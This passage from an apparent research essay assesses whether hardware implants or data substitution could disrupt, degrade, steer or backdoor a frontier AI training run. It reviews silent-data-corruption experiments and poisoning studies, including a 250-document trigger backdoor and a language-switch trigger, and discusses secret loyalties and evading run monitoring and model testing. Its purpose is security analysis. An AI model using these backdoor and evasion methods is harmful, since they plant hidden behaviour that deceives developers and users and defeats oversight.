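# Could a Hardware Implant Covertly Steer or Backdoor a Frontier AI Training Run?

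## What a training run computes, what an implant is, and what an attacker might want

A hardware implant is a component, or a hidden change to a component, that makes a machine do something its owner did not intend. Companies train frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models of their day, on clusters of specialised chips that pass through designers, factories, shippers and installers before use. Any of these parties could in principle alter a part. It is much less clear whether the altered part could make the finished model behave as the attacker chose, or could only slow, break or weaken the training run. There is no public record of anyone trying either against a frontier run, so the evidence comes from smaller models, other kinds of computation, and what training involves.

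### One training step

A language model is a very large formula with adjustable numbers called weights. In a study of how to protect weights from theft, RAND (2024) described them as the learnable parameters that encode a model's core capabilities. The weights start out random, and training adjusts them a little at a time. Each round of adjustment is called a training step.

The step starts with a batch of text, which software has already split into tokens (words or pieces of words). In the forward pass, chips convert the tokens into lists of numbers and multiply those lists by the weights, layer after layer, until the last layer produces a probability for every token that could come next. After "The capital of France is", a half-trained model might give "Paris" a probability of 0.25.

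The loss measures how badly the model predicted. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the usual objective for this stage: make each token in the text as probable as possible, given a window of $k$ tokens before it. In practice engineers flip the sign and minimise

$$L(w) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p_w(u_i \mid u_{i-k},\dots,u_{i-1})$$

where $w$ stands for all the weights together and $u_i$ for the $i$-th of the $N$ tokens in the batch. For "Paris" the loss is $-\ln 0.25$, about 1.39. If training lifts the probability to 0.5, the loss drops to 0.69.

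Next the chips run through the layers in reverse to compute the gradient, which gives the direction and size of the change to each weight that would lower the loss on this batch. The gradient has one entry per weight, and no entry is labelled with what its weight does. A concept such as "France" or a behaviour such as being polite to customers is spread over a great many weights, and each weight contributes to a great many concepts and behaviours, so an attacker would find it hard to write one in by hand.

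One machine could never get through the data in time, so developers give copies of the model to many groups of machines and feed each group different text. Gradient averaging then combines the results from all $M$ groups into one:

$$\bar g = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} g_m$$

Every group applies the same average, so the copies stay identical. An error $\delta$ in one group's gradient moves the average by only $\delta/M$, which with a thousand groups is a thousandth of the error. This division weakens an attacker's error, but what remains reaches every copy of the model at once, and a large enough error still dominates the average.

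The optimiser uses the averaged gradient to update the weights. A simplified version of the rule is $w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\, m_t$, where $\eta$ is a small step size and $m_t$ is a running average of recent gradients, which limits the effect of any one unusual batch. The running average also means that a wrong gradient keeps affecting the weights for some steps after it arrives.

The cluster periodically saves a checkpoint, a copy of the weights and the optimiser's state. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* describes checkpoints as both the recovery mechanism for a long run and a portable copy of the model. When a machine fails, engineers reload the latest checkpoint. They may also return to an older one when the run misbehaves. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which documents an open family of models whose flagship has 375 billion weights, describes using restarts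 and rollbacks against loss spikes, which are sudden jumps in a loss curve that otherwise falls smoothly. A rollback only helps if the older checkpoint is clean, because reloading corrupted weights restores the corruption.

All of this is pretraining, which produces a general-purpose model that can continue text. In post-training, developers then fine-tune the model on examples of good answers and apply reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs over others. Both procedures change the weights by the same sort of step as pretraining.

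### How big a frontier run is

The leading developers do not publish the size of their training runs, so any figure is a guess. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), uses an example with 5 trillion weights and 20 tokens of text per weight, or 100 trillion tokens. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six arithmetic operations per weight per token, or about $3\times10^{27}$ operations for the whole run. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* puts frontier clusters at hundreds of thousands of chips. If 300,000 chips each sustain $10^{15}$ useful operations per second, the run lasts ten million seconds, or nearly four months. With 50 million tokens per batch, it takes two million steps.

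The chip speed and batch size in that estimate are assumed round numbers, and the operation count is too high for the many current models that use only some of their weights on each token. The order of magnitude is still useful. An attacker who alters a handful of chips is working with a tiny share of a computation that runs for months and repeats the same step millions of times.

### Implants, pre-positioning and the air gap

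Chip engineers call a malicious circuit inside a chip a hardware Trojan. "Implant" is a broader term that also covers an extra component on a circuit board and altered firmware, the software that ships inside a component and runs it. The Foundation for American Innovation lists accelerator cards, network cards, switches and all of their firmware among the things a data-centre owner must trust, and notes that few vendors sell them. MITRE's *Hardware* entry, part of a catalogue of attacks on AI systems called ATLAS, covers any disruption or manipulation of the hardware supply chain. IAPS uses a still broader category that includes tampering with cables, cooling and power systems before installation. That breadth suits a security standard but is less useful for judging what an implant could do to a model, since a tampered cooling pump can halt a run but cannot alter its gradients.

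The attacker could be a hardware vendor or a state. *HAMLOCK* (2025), which describes an attack split between a model and the chip that runs it, assumes a hardware vendor that controls either the foundry or the design and verification stages before manufacture. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a draft set of security rules for a laboratory that expects attack by the most capable states. It assumes an adversary with the equivalent of 1,000 experts working for years, a budget of up to $1 billion, and access that a state has built up over decades. Such an organisation could plausibly get a part into a supply chain.

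An attacker who has installed an implant is still far from shaping a model with it, and little published research covers that step. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) states that Trojans in AI chips can enable "model corruption, backdoor insertion, or information extraction", but it cites a 2021 paper for the claim and does not demonstrate such an attack on a training run. *HAMLOCK*, which was written to warn about such attacks, notes that incidents on AI accelerators have not been widely observed in the wild.

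An implant is pre-positioned if someone installed it before the target computation began, for example during manufacture or delivery. Manufacture can happen a year or more before a given run. When they build the implant, its makers have to include whatever it needs in order to act, based on what they know at the time.

An air gap makes this much stricter. Shirey (2007), in *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2*, defines one as an interface between two systems that have no physical connection, where data crosses only manually, under human control, as when a person carries a disk across a room. Thiergart and colleagues want an air gap between outside networks and their whole protected network, where training happens. They are aiming for 2028 or 2029 and admit that some of their requirements depart significantly from present practice, so the air-gapped frontier cluster is closer to a plan than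 to a description of today's data centres.

An implant behind an air gap cannot receive instructions or send data back, so its makers cannot correct it. They cannot signal that the run has started, that the developer has changed the model's design, or that the implant's last intervention was too strong. They might learn something months later by querying the released model, but by then it is too late to adjust anything. If the developer keeps the model in-house, the makers may never learn anything. Thiergart and colleagues think in-house use will become more important, because they expect the value of frontier models to come increasingly from automating the developer's own research.

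One exception is that training text has to enter the cluster, and much of it comes from outside. Thiergart and colleagues require screening of all external data for this reason, and they warn that correlated attacks on software and training data could amplify each other. In principle, an attacker who can place text where a developer will collect it has a narrow one-way channel into the cluster. The attacker would have no control over whether the text passed the filters and would receive nothing back, so this channel is much more limited than the one ordinary malware has.

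### Four things an attacker might want

Two of the outcomes harm the run or the model in general. The other two make the model do something in particular.

| Outcome | What happens | Closest term in Banerjee and Aarne |
|---|---|---|
| Disruption | The run stops or falls behind, and costs more time or money | None: outside their scope |
| Degradation | The finished model is generally worse than it would have been | Model sabotage |
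| Steering | The finished model's behaviour shifts in a direction the attacker chose, with no trigger | Model subversion, chiefly "systematic ideological bias" |
| Backdoor | A behaviour stored in the weights appears only when a chosen trigger is present in the input | Model subversion, as a "basic backdoor" |

Banerjee and Aarne mainly distinguish model sabotage, which lowers a model's capabilities, from model subversion, which plants malicious behaviour so that the model itself advances the attacker's interests. This roughly matches the distinction between degradation on the one hand and steering and backdoors on the other. They count a model that wastes computing power as sabotaged, even if its answers are no worse. The untriggered bias they describe is political, while steering also covers a model that writes slightly less secure code for everybody, or that recommends one company's products.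 They leave out attacks that slow AI development by introducing bugs or inefficiencies into training infrastructure, though they call such attacks quite plausible.

They also define sabotage in terms of poisoning, and name poisoned training data as the main route to both kinds of attack. They rank direct tampering with the weights lower, partly because they expect developers to notice it. They list a compromised supply chain as one way for a state to gain access, but don't discuss a chip that miscalculates. Their terms therefore apply to hardware attacks too, but they estimated difficulty for attackers who work through data.

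Their third kind of subversion is the sophisticated secret loyalty, a model's hidden disposition to advance a particular person's or group's interests in any situation. Since it needs no trigger, it is an extreme case of steering. Banerjee and Aarne say that a secret loyalty differs from a basic backdoor mainly in how capable the model is, and that the method of attack may be identical. They judged that the models of early 2026 lacked the situational awareness and agency to scheme for someone else, but such judgements go out of date quickly.

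A state that fears losing an AI race gains from any delay to its rival and from any hidden weakness in the rival's model. In a shorter essay on the same subject, Banerjee gives two public precedents for states sabotaging each other's technology. The CIA's Operation Merlin passed flawed nuclear weapon designs to Iran. Stuxnet, malware that most observers attribute to the United States and Israel, destroyed Iranian centrifuges by subtly changing how they ran while the operators saw normal readings. He adds that the public does not hear about successful sabotage, which is fair. However, both operations aimed to make something fail rather than to make the target's own product work for the attacker.

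Once a model is in wide use, an attacker gains more from controlling it than from damaging it. Banerjee and Aarne open with a story set in 2028, in which Chinese intelligence plants a backdoor in a popular coding agent through poisoned public code. The agent inserts exploitable bugs whenever it recognises an American codebase, and within weeks banks and government agencies are running the buggy code. Banerjee doubts that it would go so smoothly. He thinks testers would plausibly catch a trigger as broad as "American code" before release, because it would fire so often. A narrower trigger, such as one odd variable name, would be easier to hide but would affect only the code that contains it.

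### Where the definitions strain

An attack that makes a model bad at fluid dynamics but leaves its other abilities intact is technically a form of steering, because it has to target whatever bears on fluid dynamics and spare the rest. General degradation requires no such selection. Miyazono's *Preventing AI Sleeper Agents* describes a narrower case, in which a system becomes "incredibly dovish or simply unreliable" when someone mentions a particular city. The city's name is a trigger, which makes this a backdoor even if the planted behaviour is only being wrong. Steering shades into a backdoor somewhere between these two cases, but the exact boundary matters little, because feasibility depends on how selective the attack has to be.

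Unselective damage can also affect some of a model's abilities more than others. If noise in the arithmetic ruined long calculations before it ruined prose, the model would end up worse at math even though no one had targeted it. An attacker who knew this pattern in advance could exploit it, but could only damage the abilities that the noise happened to affect.

Suppose a faulty chip accidentally shifts a model's politics. This is not an attack, because Shirey defines an attack as an intentional act. If the chip's makers maliciously built it to produce random errors, and those errors shift the model's politics, then there is an attack. It counts as degradation, with the political shift as a side effect, because the attackers did not choose the direction of the shift.

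Repeating the run many times could distinguish steering from random errors. Here $\Delta$ is the change in some measure of political lean between a run with the implant and a run without it. Steering would shift the average $\Delta$ in the direction the attacker wanted, while random errors would scatter the values or shift them in a direction nobody chose. One shifted model is weak evidence of steering, because two healthy runs that start from different random weights also differ a little. Researchers can afford to repeat a small model's run twenty times, but nobody will do that with a frontier model. A claim of steering at that scale would therefore have to rest on finding the implant or understanding how it works.

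*Hardware-Triggered Backdoors* (2026) shows that the minor numerical differences between hardware platforms are enough to support a backdoor that activates only on selected devices. The same model can receive the same input on two machines and misbehave on only one of them. It seems more sensible to treat the machine as the trigger than to follow the definition literally and exclude this case because the input contains no trigger. The hidden behaviour is still in the weights, and it still depends on a condition that the attacker chose.

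Disruption that only slows a training run can still lead to a weaker model, because a developer with a fixed launch date may respond by training on less text. The attacker can cause this without changing any of the numbers the model learns from.

### Five conditions for a covert, targeted attack

A covert attack that plants a chosen behaviour, whether by steering or through a backdoor, has to meet all of these conditions.

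1. Reach: the implant can alter values that shape the weights, such as the training text, intermediate results, gradients, the optimiser's state or the weights themselves.
2. Precision: its alterations are exact enough to encode the behaviour the attacker wants, and do not merely add noise.
3. Knowledge: its makers knew enough about the model and the run, before either existed in final form, to work out what those alterations should be.
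4. Survival: the behaviour lasts through the rest of pretraining and through post-training.
5. Escape from notice: neither the monitoring of the run nor the testing of the finished model exposes the attack before it has served its purpose.

An attacker who only wants to disrupt a run needs reach at most, since cutting the power or cooling stops the run without altering any value in it. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a study of pretraining on 504 chips, notes that a single run can keep hundreds of chips in lockstep for weeks, and that its operators should expect interruptions and restarts. Lockstep makes a cluster fragile because, when gradient averaging has to wait for every group, one stalled machine stalls all of them. Checkpoints limit the damage. If the cluster saves one every hour, a crash at a random moment loses half an hour of work on average, plus the time to restart. To delay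 a run substantially, an implant therefore has to interrupt it many times or break something that takes long to replace.

The attacker doesn't need secrecy here, because a visibly stopped run is still a success. Hiding the cause does help, since engineers who blame a software bug will leave the compromised part in place. That mistake is plausible because training runs have plenty of real software bugs. *From Detection to Recovery* cites a team training a model of 102 billion weights whose data loading took more than eight hours to initialise because processes were contending for the same locks.

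To degrade a model covertly, an implant needs reach and must avoid detection. It doesn't need precision, because the errors can be random, and its makers need to know little about the model beyond how large an error it will tolerate. It also matters less whether early damage lasts, as long as the implant keeps acting until the end of the run, though later training on clean machines might repair some of the harm. The difficulty is making the errors large enough to hurt the model but small enough to pass for ordinary training problems.

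Training runs have ordinary problems that could mask an implant's effects. *K2-Horizon* reports loss spikes that persist late into training. It also describes a detector that compares the current loss with its recent history and flags any jump above a set threshold, so at least some developers are watching the loss closely.

Banerjee and Aarne consider sabotage relatively straightforward to detect with performance monitoring and benchmarks. Banerjee is more cautious in his essay, where he grants that some attacks could hurt real-world performance without lowering benchmark scores, and that a developer who sees a drop may struggle to find its source. His caution looks right for a frontier run, because the developer has never seen the undamaged model and can only compare the trained model with a forecast. If the model comes out 2% below the forecast, there are many possible explanations other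 than sabotage.

None of these exemptions applies to a covert targeted attack. An imprecise change only damages the model. To be precise, the attacker must know what to change, and the implant's makers cannot send missing information later across an air gap. If post-training erases the behaviour, the developer ships a normal model. If someone notices the attack in time, the developer can discard the run and look for the cause.

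Multiplying the probabilities of the five conditions can make the attack look less likely than it is. If each condition had an even chance, assuming the earlier ones held, the attack would succeed one time in 32. But anyone can make an event look unlikely by splitting it into enough stages, and these conditions depend on one another. For instance, an implant that can change the training text may need far less precision than one that changes gradients, because ordinary training would then turn the altered text into changes in the weights.

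Other links work against the attacker. Pushing the weights harder should make the effect more likely to survive later training, but it should also disturb the run more. A broader trigger makes a backdoor more useful but gives testers more chances to set it off by accident.

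## What wrong arithmetic does to a training run

Chips sometimes miscalculate without signaling an error, which engineers call silent data corruption. In large clusters, this happens by accident often enough that several groups have studied its effect on training. Their results are the closest evidence on crude interference by an implant, because a chip built to miscalculate occasionally would give the training software the same sort of wrong numbers as a chip that was wearing out.

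### How one wrong number spreads

Training chips store many of their numbers in 8 or 16 bits, split between a sign, an exponent that sets the scale, and a fraction that sets the digits. Flipping a fraction bit changes the number slightly, but flipping an exponent bit can change it by orders of magnitude. *LLM-PRISM* (Tyagi, Hukerikar et al., 2026) gives the example of 3.141 turning into 3,248. Real faults can cause even larger errors. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng et al., 2026) traces the errors of a defective GPU, the type of chip most developers train on, to a matrix multiplication whose correct answer was $-8.58\times10^{20}$. The chip sometimes returned a value near zero, sometimes a large number with the wrong sign, and sometimes infinity.

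An error in the forward pass spreads to many other values when the next layer multiplies the wrong value by its weights. Models rescale values between layers, which often shrinks the error. The chip discards these intermediate values after use, so a forward error lasts only if it changes the gradient. An error in the backward pass can change the gradient directly. Gradient averaging then dilutes the error but spreads it to every copy of the model, and the optimiser's running averages carry it into the next few updates.

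The effects of most arithmetic errors fade, because the next clean batch produces a gradient that lowers the loss from wherever the error left the weights. The run can recover even if its weights never return to the path they were on.

Training software usually has two safeguards against extreme values. One looks for NaN ("not a number"), the marker for an undefined result, and skips the update if it finds one. Almost any calculation that includes a NaN returns another NaN, so a single one could otherwise fill the whole model. The other safeguard, gradient clipping, limits the overall length of the gradient $g$ to a threshold $\tau$:

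$$\tilde g = g\cdot\min\left(1,\ \frac{\tau}{\lVert g\rVert}\right)$$

If one wrong entry makes the gradient 1,000 times longer than the clipping threshold $\tau$, clipping divides every entry by 1,000. The update then has a normal size, but it points almost entirely along the wrong entry, and the correct entries have almost no effect. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026) describes what happens if the gradient's length becomes infinite. The scaling factor becomes zero, so the batch contributes nothing and the optimiser uses only its average of older gradients.

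### How often real clusters miscalculate

Most hardware failures are not silent. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 GPUs in 2024, hardware failed about every 2.78 hours, according to figures repeated in *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025). That is more than 460 failures over 54 days, and Meta attributed six interruptions to silent corruption. Google estimated that silent corruption occurred every week or two while it trained its first Gemini models. Both figures are old and include only the faults that somebody noticed.

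The newest counts come from ByteDance, in July 2026. Lei and colleagues ran a detector inside the company's training jobs for 35 million GPU-hours and found 18 incidents on 13 faulty GPUs. Only three of the incidents had shown up as training failures. Other checks found one more faulty GPU, and the team says it cannot rule out others.

That is one detected incident per 1.9 million GPU-hours. At the same rate, a run of nearly four months on 300,000 chips would have more than 400 incidents. This estimate is rough because other chips may fail at different rates, and ByteDance's rate fell as engineers removed bad GPUs (13 incidents in the first half of the deployment, 5 in the second). But even with a tenth as many incidents, an implant's errors could be hidden among many accidental ones.

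These faults are also hard to diagnose. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines 23 defective GPUs from ByteDance's clusters and reports that generic stress tests miss more than 60% of such devices. In one case, engineers started ten runs from the same checkpoint on the same cluster. At least six had loss spikes, at different steps, while others ran normally. The engineers correctly suspected hardware, but the paper says developers usually suspect software first and may spend days or weeks looking for a bug that doesn't exist.

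### Training on chips known to be faulty

*Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) paired 15 machines that had failed a cloud provider's stress tests with healthy ones. A compiler fixed the order of every operation, so all healthy machines produced bit-identical results. Any difference within a pair therefore came from the fault.

The researchers first tested single blocks of the model. After each block, they overwrote the faulty machine's output with the healthy machine's so that errors could not build up. Twelve of the 15 machines miscalculated in this test. The worst got nearly 3% of the values in one type of block wrong, while three others got fewer than one in a billion wrong. The errors tended to come in bursts, and some wrong values were off by more than a hundred times the correct value.

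Next they let errors build up through one whole training step, compared the gradients, and then reset the faulty machine's weights to the healthy ones. They measured the length of the error relative to the length of the true gradient:

$$\frac{\lVert g' - g\rVert}{\lVert g\rVert}$$

where $g'$ is the gradient from the faulty machine. The worst value on any machine at any step was 5.1%. Large errors in individual values had mostly washed out by the time they reached the gradient.

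Finally, they let the errors accumulate uncorrected over a period of pretraining. The loss curves on the faulty machines were nearly identical to the healthy machine's, but the weights drifted steadily away from the healthy machine's weights. They also fine-tuned Mistral-7B, an existing model with about 7 billion weights, on six sets of multiple-choice questions. Most of the models fine-tuned on faulty machines scored about as well as the one fine-tuned on the healthy machine. Runs whose loss spiked early had time to recover, but on one machine a spike near the end of fine-tuning left a model that got every question in one set wrong.

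These tests overstate the danger in one respect, because the faulty machine trained the whole model, with no healthy machines to dilute its errors. They may also understate it, because the pretraining runs were short. Ma and colleagues saw no loss spikes in pretraining but suggest that longer runs or larger models might have produced some.

*Connecting the Impact of Silent Data Corruption With Different Training Characteristics* (Pei, Lausen and Karypis, 2025), by three members of the same group, examines when the faults matter by varying the training settings on 12 faulty machines. With stable settings, the worst machine's final loss was only 0.17% above the healthy machine's. With a less stable optimiser setting, the worst gap grew to 3.08%. With a learning rate (step size $\eta$) ten times the default, one run diverged, meaning its loss climbed and never came back down.

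That high learning rate also gave the best result on healthy hardware, so a developer who tunes a run for performance may make it less tolerant of bad arithmetic. Model size also mattered on one machine, which showed no errors with the default model but produced NaNs with a wider one. That run also diverged, even with the affected steps skipped.

### Why different weights are not a chosen behaviour

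The drift in these experiments shows that bad hardware can, in a sense, quietly turn a model into a different model. But the experiments measured only $\lVert w' - w\rVert$, the distance between the faulty weights $w'$ and the healthy weights $w$, and not the direction of the change. A model with billions of weights can move the same distance in a vast number of directions, and nearly all of them have nothing to do with any behaviour an attacker might want.

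Ma and colleagues found that the weights drifted at similar rates on most of the faulty machines, despite large differences in how often and how badly the machines miscalculated. One machine made no errors until step 450, and then its weights quickly drifted too. They conclude that an error mostly just shifts training onto a slightly different path, and the shape of the loss causes the rest of the drift.

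Crude errors are a poor way to steer a model, because training amplifies a tiny error into a large difference in weights that the attacker would find very hard to predict.

Training on faulty machines changed a model's answers about as much as reshuffling the training examples did. On one question set, models from faulty machines disagreed with the healthy model on up to 6.2% of answers, excluding one model that collapsed. A model trained on a healthy machine with the examples in a different order disagreed on 6.7%. Reshuffling doesn't plant a behaviour, so disagreement of this size isn't evidence that the faults planted one. Ma and colleagues tested only loss and multiple-choice answers, so they could have missed a shift in something like political lean, though any such shift would have been accidental.

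### Errors that researchers inject on purpose

Faulty machines are scarce and unpredictable, so other groups inject errors into healthy ones. Altenbernd and colleagues flipped bits inside matrix multiplications while training models of 60 million, 350 million and 1.3 billion weights, each on a single GPU. Only flips in the exponent had a measurable effect on the loss. In one series of tests on the smallest model, they kept the type of error fixed and varied its frequency. After 1,000 steps, the loss was 4.30 without errors, 7.38 with an error in every step, 4.77 with an error in one step in ten, 4.33 with one in a hundred, and 4.30 with one in a thousand.

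They then trained all three models for 10,000 steps, with a fault about once every hundred steps that lasted one to five steps. The faults raised the final loss from 3.50 to 3.61 on the smallest model, from 3.25 to 3.37 on the middle one, and from 3.26 to 3.34 on the largest. Runs without faults had reached the same losses 3,000 to 4,000 steps earlier, so each fault set training back by 30 to 40 steps on average.

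As a remedy, Altenbernd and colleagues watch for sudden jumps in the size of the weight updates and in the length of the gradient, and repeat the latest training step when one appears. This returned all three models to their fault-free losses and slowed training by about 1%. But they switched off the fault during the repeat, so the test did not cover a chip that makes the same error twice, which would be harder to handle. They also say that their faults were far more frequent than real ones and that they did not test training across many machines.

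Tyagi and colleagues simulated defects in the design of NVIDIA's H100 chip, kept the ones that the chip's protections missed, and replayed the resulting errors in 7,664 complete training runs. The runs trained two versions of GPT-2, with 124 million and 355 million weights. Each run used 16 GPUs across several machines, and one GPU was faulty. The researchers counted a run as unchanged if its perplexity, which is $e^{\text{loss}}$, ended within 1% of the clean value, because clean runs also varied by that much.

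Between 57% and 76% of the runs were unchanged, depending on the model and the number format. The rest of the results for the smaller model also depended heavily on the format:

| Number format | Crashed | Finished, but changed by more than 1% |
|---|---|---|
| FP16 (16 bits, more for the fraction) | 16.7% | 11.0% |
| BF16 (16 bits, more for the exponent) | 26.9% | 6.3% |
| FP8 (8 bits) | 41.9% | 0.5% |

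Tyagi and colleagues describe four patterns behind these figures. Rare faults caused isolated spikes in the loss, after which it returned to normal. More frequent faults overwhelmed the safeguards, and the loss kept rising. A third group of runs had no NaNs or obvious instability, but the loss settled above the level of a clean run. In the last group, the loss stayed normal throughout while the weights drifted.

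Even this last pattern did some harm. On reading-comprehension and pronoun-resolution tests, versions of the larger model that had recovered from spikes or merely drifted scored somewhat below the clean model, despite nearly normal perplexity. Small models do poorly on such tests anyway, so the size of the drop is a poor guide to the effect on a frontier model, but it does show that a model can be damaged even when its loss curve looks normal.

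Yu and colleagues (2025) carried out the largest campaign by number of runs, corrupting the forward pass, the gradients and the optimiser's state in more than 300,000 runs. Tyagi and colleagues list it at over 5,000 hours of computing, or about a minute per run. That is long enough to see whether a fault causes an immediate crash or spike, but it seems too short for lasting damage to show. Tyagi and colleagues argue that earlier training studies were often too short to reveal delayed spikes, divergence or slow corruption.

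*TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured both the largest gap between the faulty and clean loss at any point and the gap at the end. Some forward-pass errors made the loss jump and then faded, while others barely changed it at first but left the largest gap at the end. An engineer who investigates only the biggest spikes could therefore be looking at the less important faults.

They also trained a model with about a billion weights and corrupted values at nearly every step for about 800 steps. The run diverged when each injection contained 100,000 wrong values, but with only ten it finished with a loss 0.017 higher than the clean run's. Their protection method, which rechecks some calculations and monitors others, brought the loss in the ten-value test back to almost exactly the clean level.

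The same test provides an independent check on two earlier remedies. With ten-value errors, a method by Altenbernd and colleagues reduced the final gap from 0.017 to 0.011, while a learned detector by Yu and colleagues barely reduced it. The test may understate how well the detector works, because Xia and colleagues had to adapt it to models it was not built for. With 100,000-value errors, which had made the unprotected run diverge, the Altenbernd method left a gap of only 0.005, so it seems to have prevented less of the harm from small errors than from large ones. The learned detector kept that run from diverging but left a gap of 0.094, far larger than with ten-value errors.

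The injection studies disagree about where errors do the most harm. Altenbernd and colleagues found the forward pass robust and the backward pass fragile, while Tyagi and colleagues found forward errors among the most damaging. The two groups injected different kinds of error on different numbers of machines, which may explain the disagreement. Predictions about how a particular fault would affect an untested system deserve little confidence.

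### Could hidden errors weaken a frontier model?

Large errors are easy to notice. In a ByteDance run on about 10,000 GPUs, one faulty chip caused clear spikes in the loss and the gradient, and engineers removed it and resumed training. Rolling back removes most of the damage if the engineers still have a clean checkpoint. But Zheng and colleagues estimate that a GPU that visibly disturbs the loss only once in 10,000 steps may have corrupted ten or more checkpoints before anyone finds it.

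Small errors often have no measurable effect. The 0.17% rise that Pei and colleagues saw under stable settings is about what chance could produce, and Altenbernd and colleagues could not distinguish training with one error per thousand steps from training with none.

At least in small models, errors in a range between these sizes lower quality without an obvious warning sign. The clearest evidence is the runs that settled at a higher loss than the clean run without visible trouble. Such errors would be harder to recognise in a frontier run, which has no error-free version to compare with.

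It is much less clear that the range is wide enough to be useful at frontier scale. One faulty GPU in 16 contributes a far larger share of each update than one in 300,000, so a single bad chip in the larger cluster would need much larger errors to do the same harm. Lower-precision arithmetic may also narrow the range. With the 8-bit format, nearly every run of the smaller GPT-2 either crashed or finished normally. Lei and colleagues describe 8-bit formats as already standard in modern training.

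The attacker's gain would also be modest. If hidden errors set a run of two million steps back by 5%, they would undo 100,000 steps, which is less than six days' work in a run of nearly four months. At 30 to 40 steps per fault, that would take around 3,000 faults, or about one an hour. The per-fault figure comes from strong faults with no healthy machines to dilute them, and those faults left bumps in the loss. This estimate is rough because nobody knows how the setback per fault changes with scale, but it suggests that an attacker relying on occasional strong errors would struggle to do much damage without being noticed. Weaker, steadier errors would be harder to notice, and the published experiments provide less evidence of how far they would set back a large model.

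The best argument that such an attack could work is that a manufacturer could alter a design and put the same fault in every chip of a shipment. Tyagi and colleagues assume at most one defect in the whole system, which is sensible for accidents, since chips rarely wear out in the same way at the same time. With matching faults, averaging would dilute the errors much less, and not at all if they all pushed the same way. None of these studies tested thousands of matching faults. Identical errors would leave more evidence, but they could also go undetected by any check that compares one altered chip with another.

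The evidence on accidental faults also has a selection problem. Ma and colleagues could only borrow machines that had failed a test, and ByteDance could only count incidents that its tools or engineers caught. Both samples therefore lack faults that nobody has detected, and a saboteur would most want to imitate those.

Most importantly, worn circuits make errors that are unrelated to what the model is learning. Experiments with them can show how much undirected error a training run tolerates, and they give no evidence that such error produces a behaviour anyone chose. They cannot show how much someone could do with errors calculated in advance to push particular weights in a particular direction.

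## Planting a behaviour by changing what the model reads

If a compromised part of the cluster replaced some training examples, the healthy chips would adjust the weights to fit the replacements. The attacker would have to decide what the model should learn but not which weights to change, so this way of planting a behaviour requires the least precision.

### Why substitution is equivalent to data poisoning

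In ordinary data poisoning, an attacker plants a behaviour by adding or changing examples in the training data, for instance by publishing web pages that a developer will later collect. Hardware could do the same thing at a later stage. The gradient depends on the current weights $w$ and the examples that reach the chips. If an implant replaces a clean example $x$ with an altered one $x'$, the chips compute

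$$\nabla L(w; x')$$

which is exactly what they would have computed if $x'$ had been in the dataset from the start. The model learns the same thing in both cases, so experiments on data poisoning also apply to hardware that substitutes the same examples at the same points in the run.

A poisoned web page has to get past the developer's filters and then stays in the stored dataset, where investigators can find it. A substituted example is introduced after filtering, so it never appears in the stored dataset. Anthropic has called poisoning "somewhat defense-favored" because the attacker has to choose the examples before the defender inspects the dataset and the trained model. Substitution makes inspecting the dataset useless, but inspecting the trained model can still help.

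Forethought's rough research note *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) proposes that companies track all training data in a tamper-proof way, partly to stop attackers from inserting untracked poison. But if the developer records the data before an implant substitutes other text, the record will match the stored text and not what the model learned from.

Gradient averaging protects less against this attack than against bad arithmetic. A poisoned document gets the same weight in the batch as a clean one, and the poisoning experiments already include that dilution. The implant also wouldn't have to be in every machine. In the earlier example of 100 trillion tokens and 300,000 chips, each chip's share is about 333 million tokens, far more than some published attacks needed to poison.

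### Backdoors from 250 documents

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, measured how much poisoned text a model has to read to pick up a planted behaviour. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion weights. At every size they trained models on about 20 tokens per weight, and at the two smaller sizes they also trained models on half and double that amount. The datasets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each dataset and trained every combination three times.

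The trigger was the word "SUDO" in angle brackets, and the planted behaviour was to write gibberish after it. Each poisoned document had up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then the trigger, then 400 to 900 random tokens. The researchers gave the models 300 ordinary passages with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of the continuations. They counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, and the models still wrote normally without the trigger. The attack failed with 100 documents.

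Success depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their share of the data. At the standard ratio of training data to model size, the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, yet 250 poisoned documents worked on both.

A likely reason is that the trigger almost never appears in clean text, so training on clean text does little to undo what the model has learned to do after it. If so, steering a model without a trigger should take more poison than planting a backdoor, because the poison has to counteract all the clean data on the same subject. The share of poison in the data could then matter after all, but Souly and colleagues tested only backdoors.

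They tested a second behaviour by resuming the training of a public model with 6.9 billion weights and teaching it to switch from English to German after three made-up Latin words. The number of poisoned examples again mattered most. Packing many of them into each batch made them less effective, perhaps because the model needs a certain number of separate updates on poisoned data. The stage of training made little difference when the learning rate was the same. Checkpoints from a quarter of the way through, halfway through and near the end of the original run all learned the switch after four batches containing only poisoned examples.

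Fine-tuning gave similar results. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, learned the language switch from 50 to 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000 examples or 100,000. Souly and colleagues fitted formulas to their fine-tuning results, and in these formulas the number of poisoned examples needed grows roughly as $\log\log n$, where $n$ is the dataset size. Squaring the dataset size then adds only about five to seven poisoned examples. They warn that many other formulas would fit equally well, so extrapolating far from these would be a mistake.

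The learning rate had a much larger effect than the amount of clean data. Reducing the learning rate to a sixteenth raised the number of poisoned examples needed from 20 to 90. An attacker who has to choose the amount of poison in advance would therefore need a generous margin.

### The same poison in a frontier run

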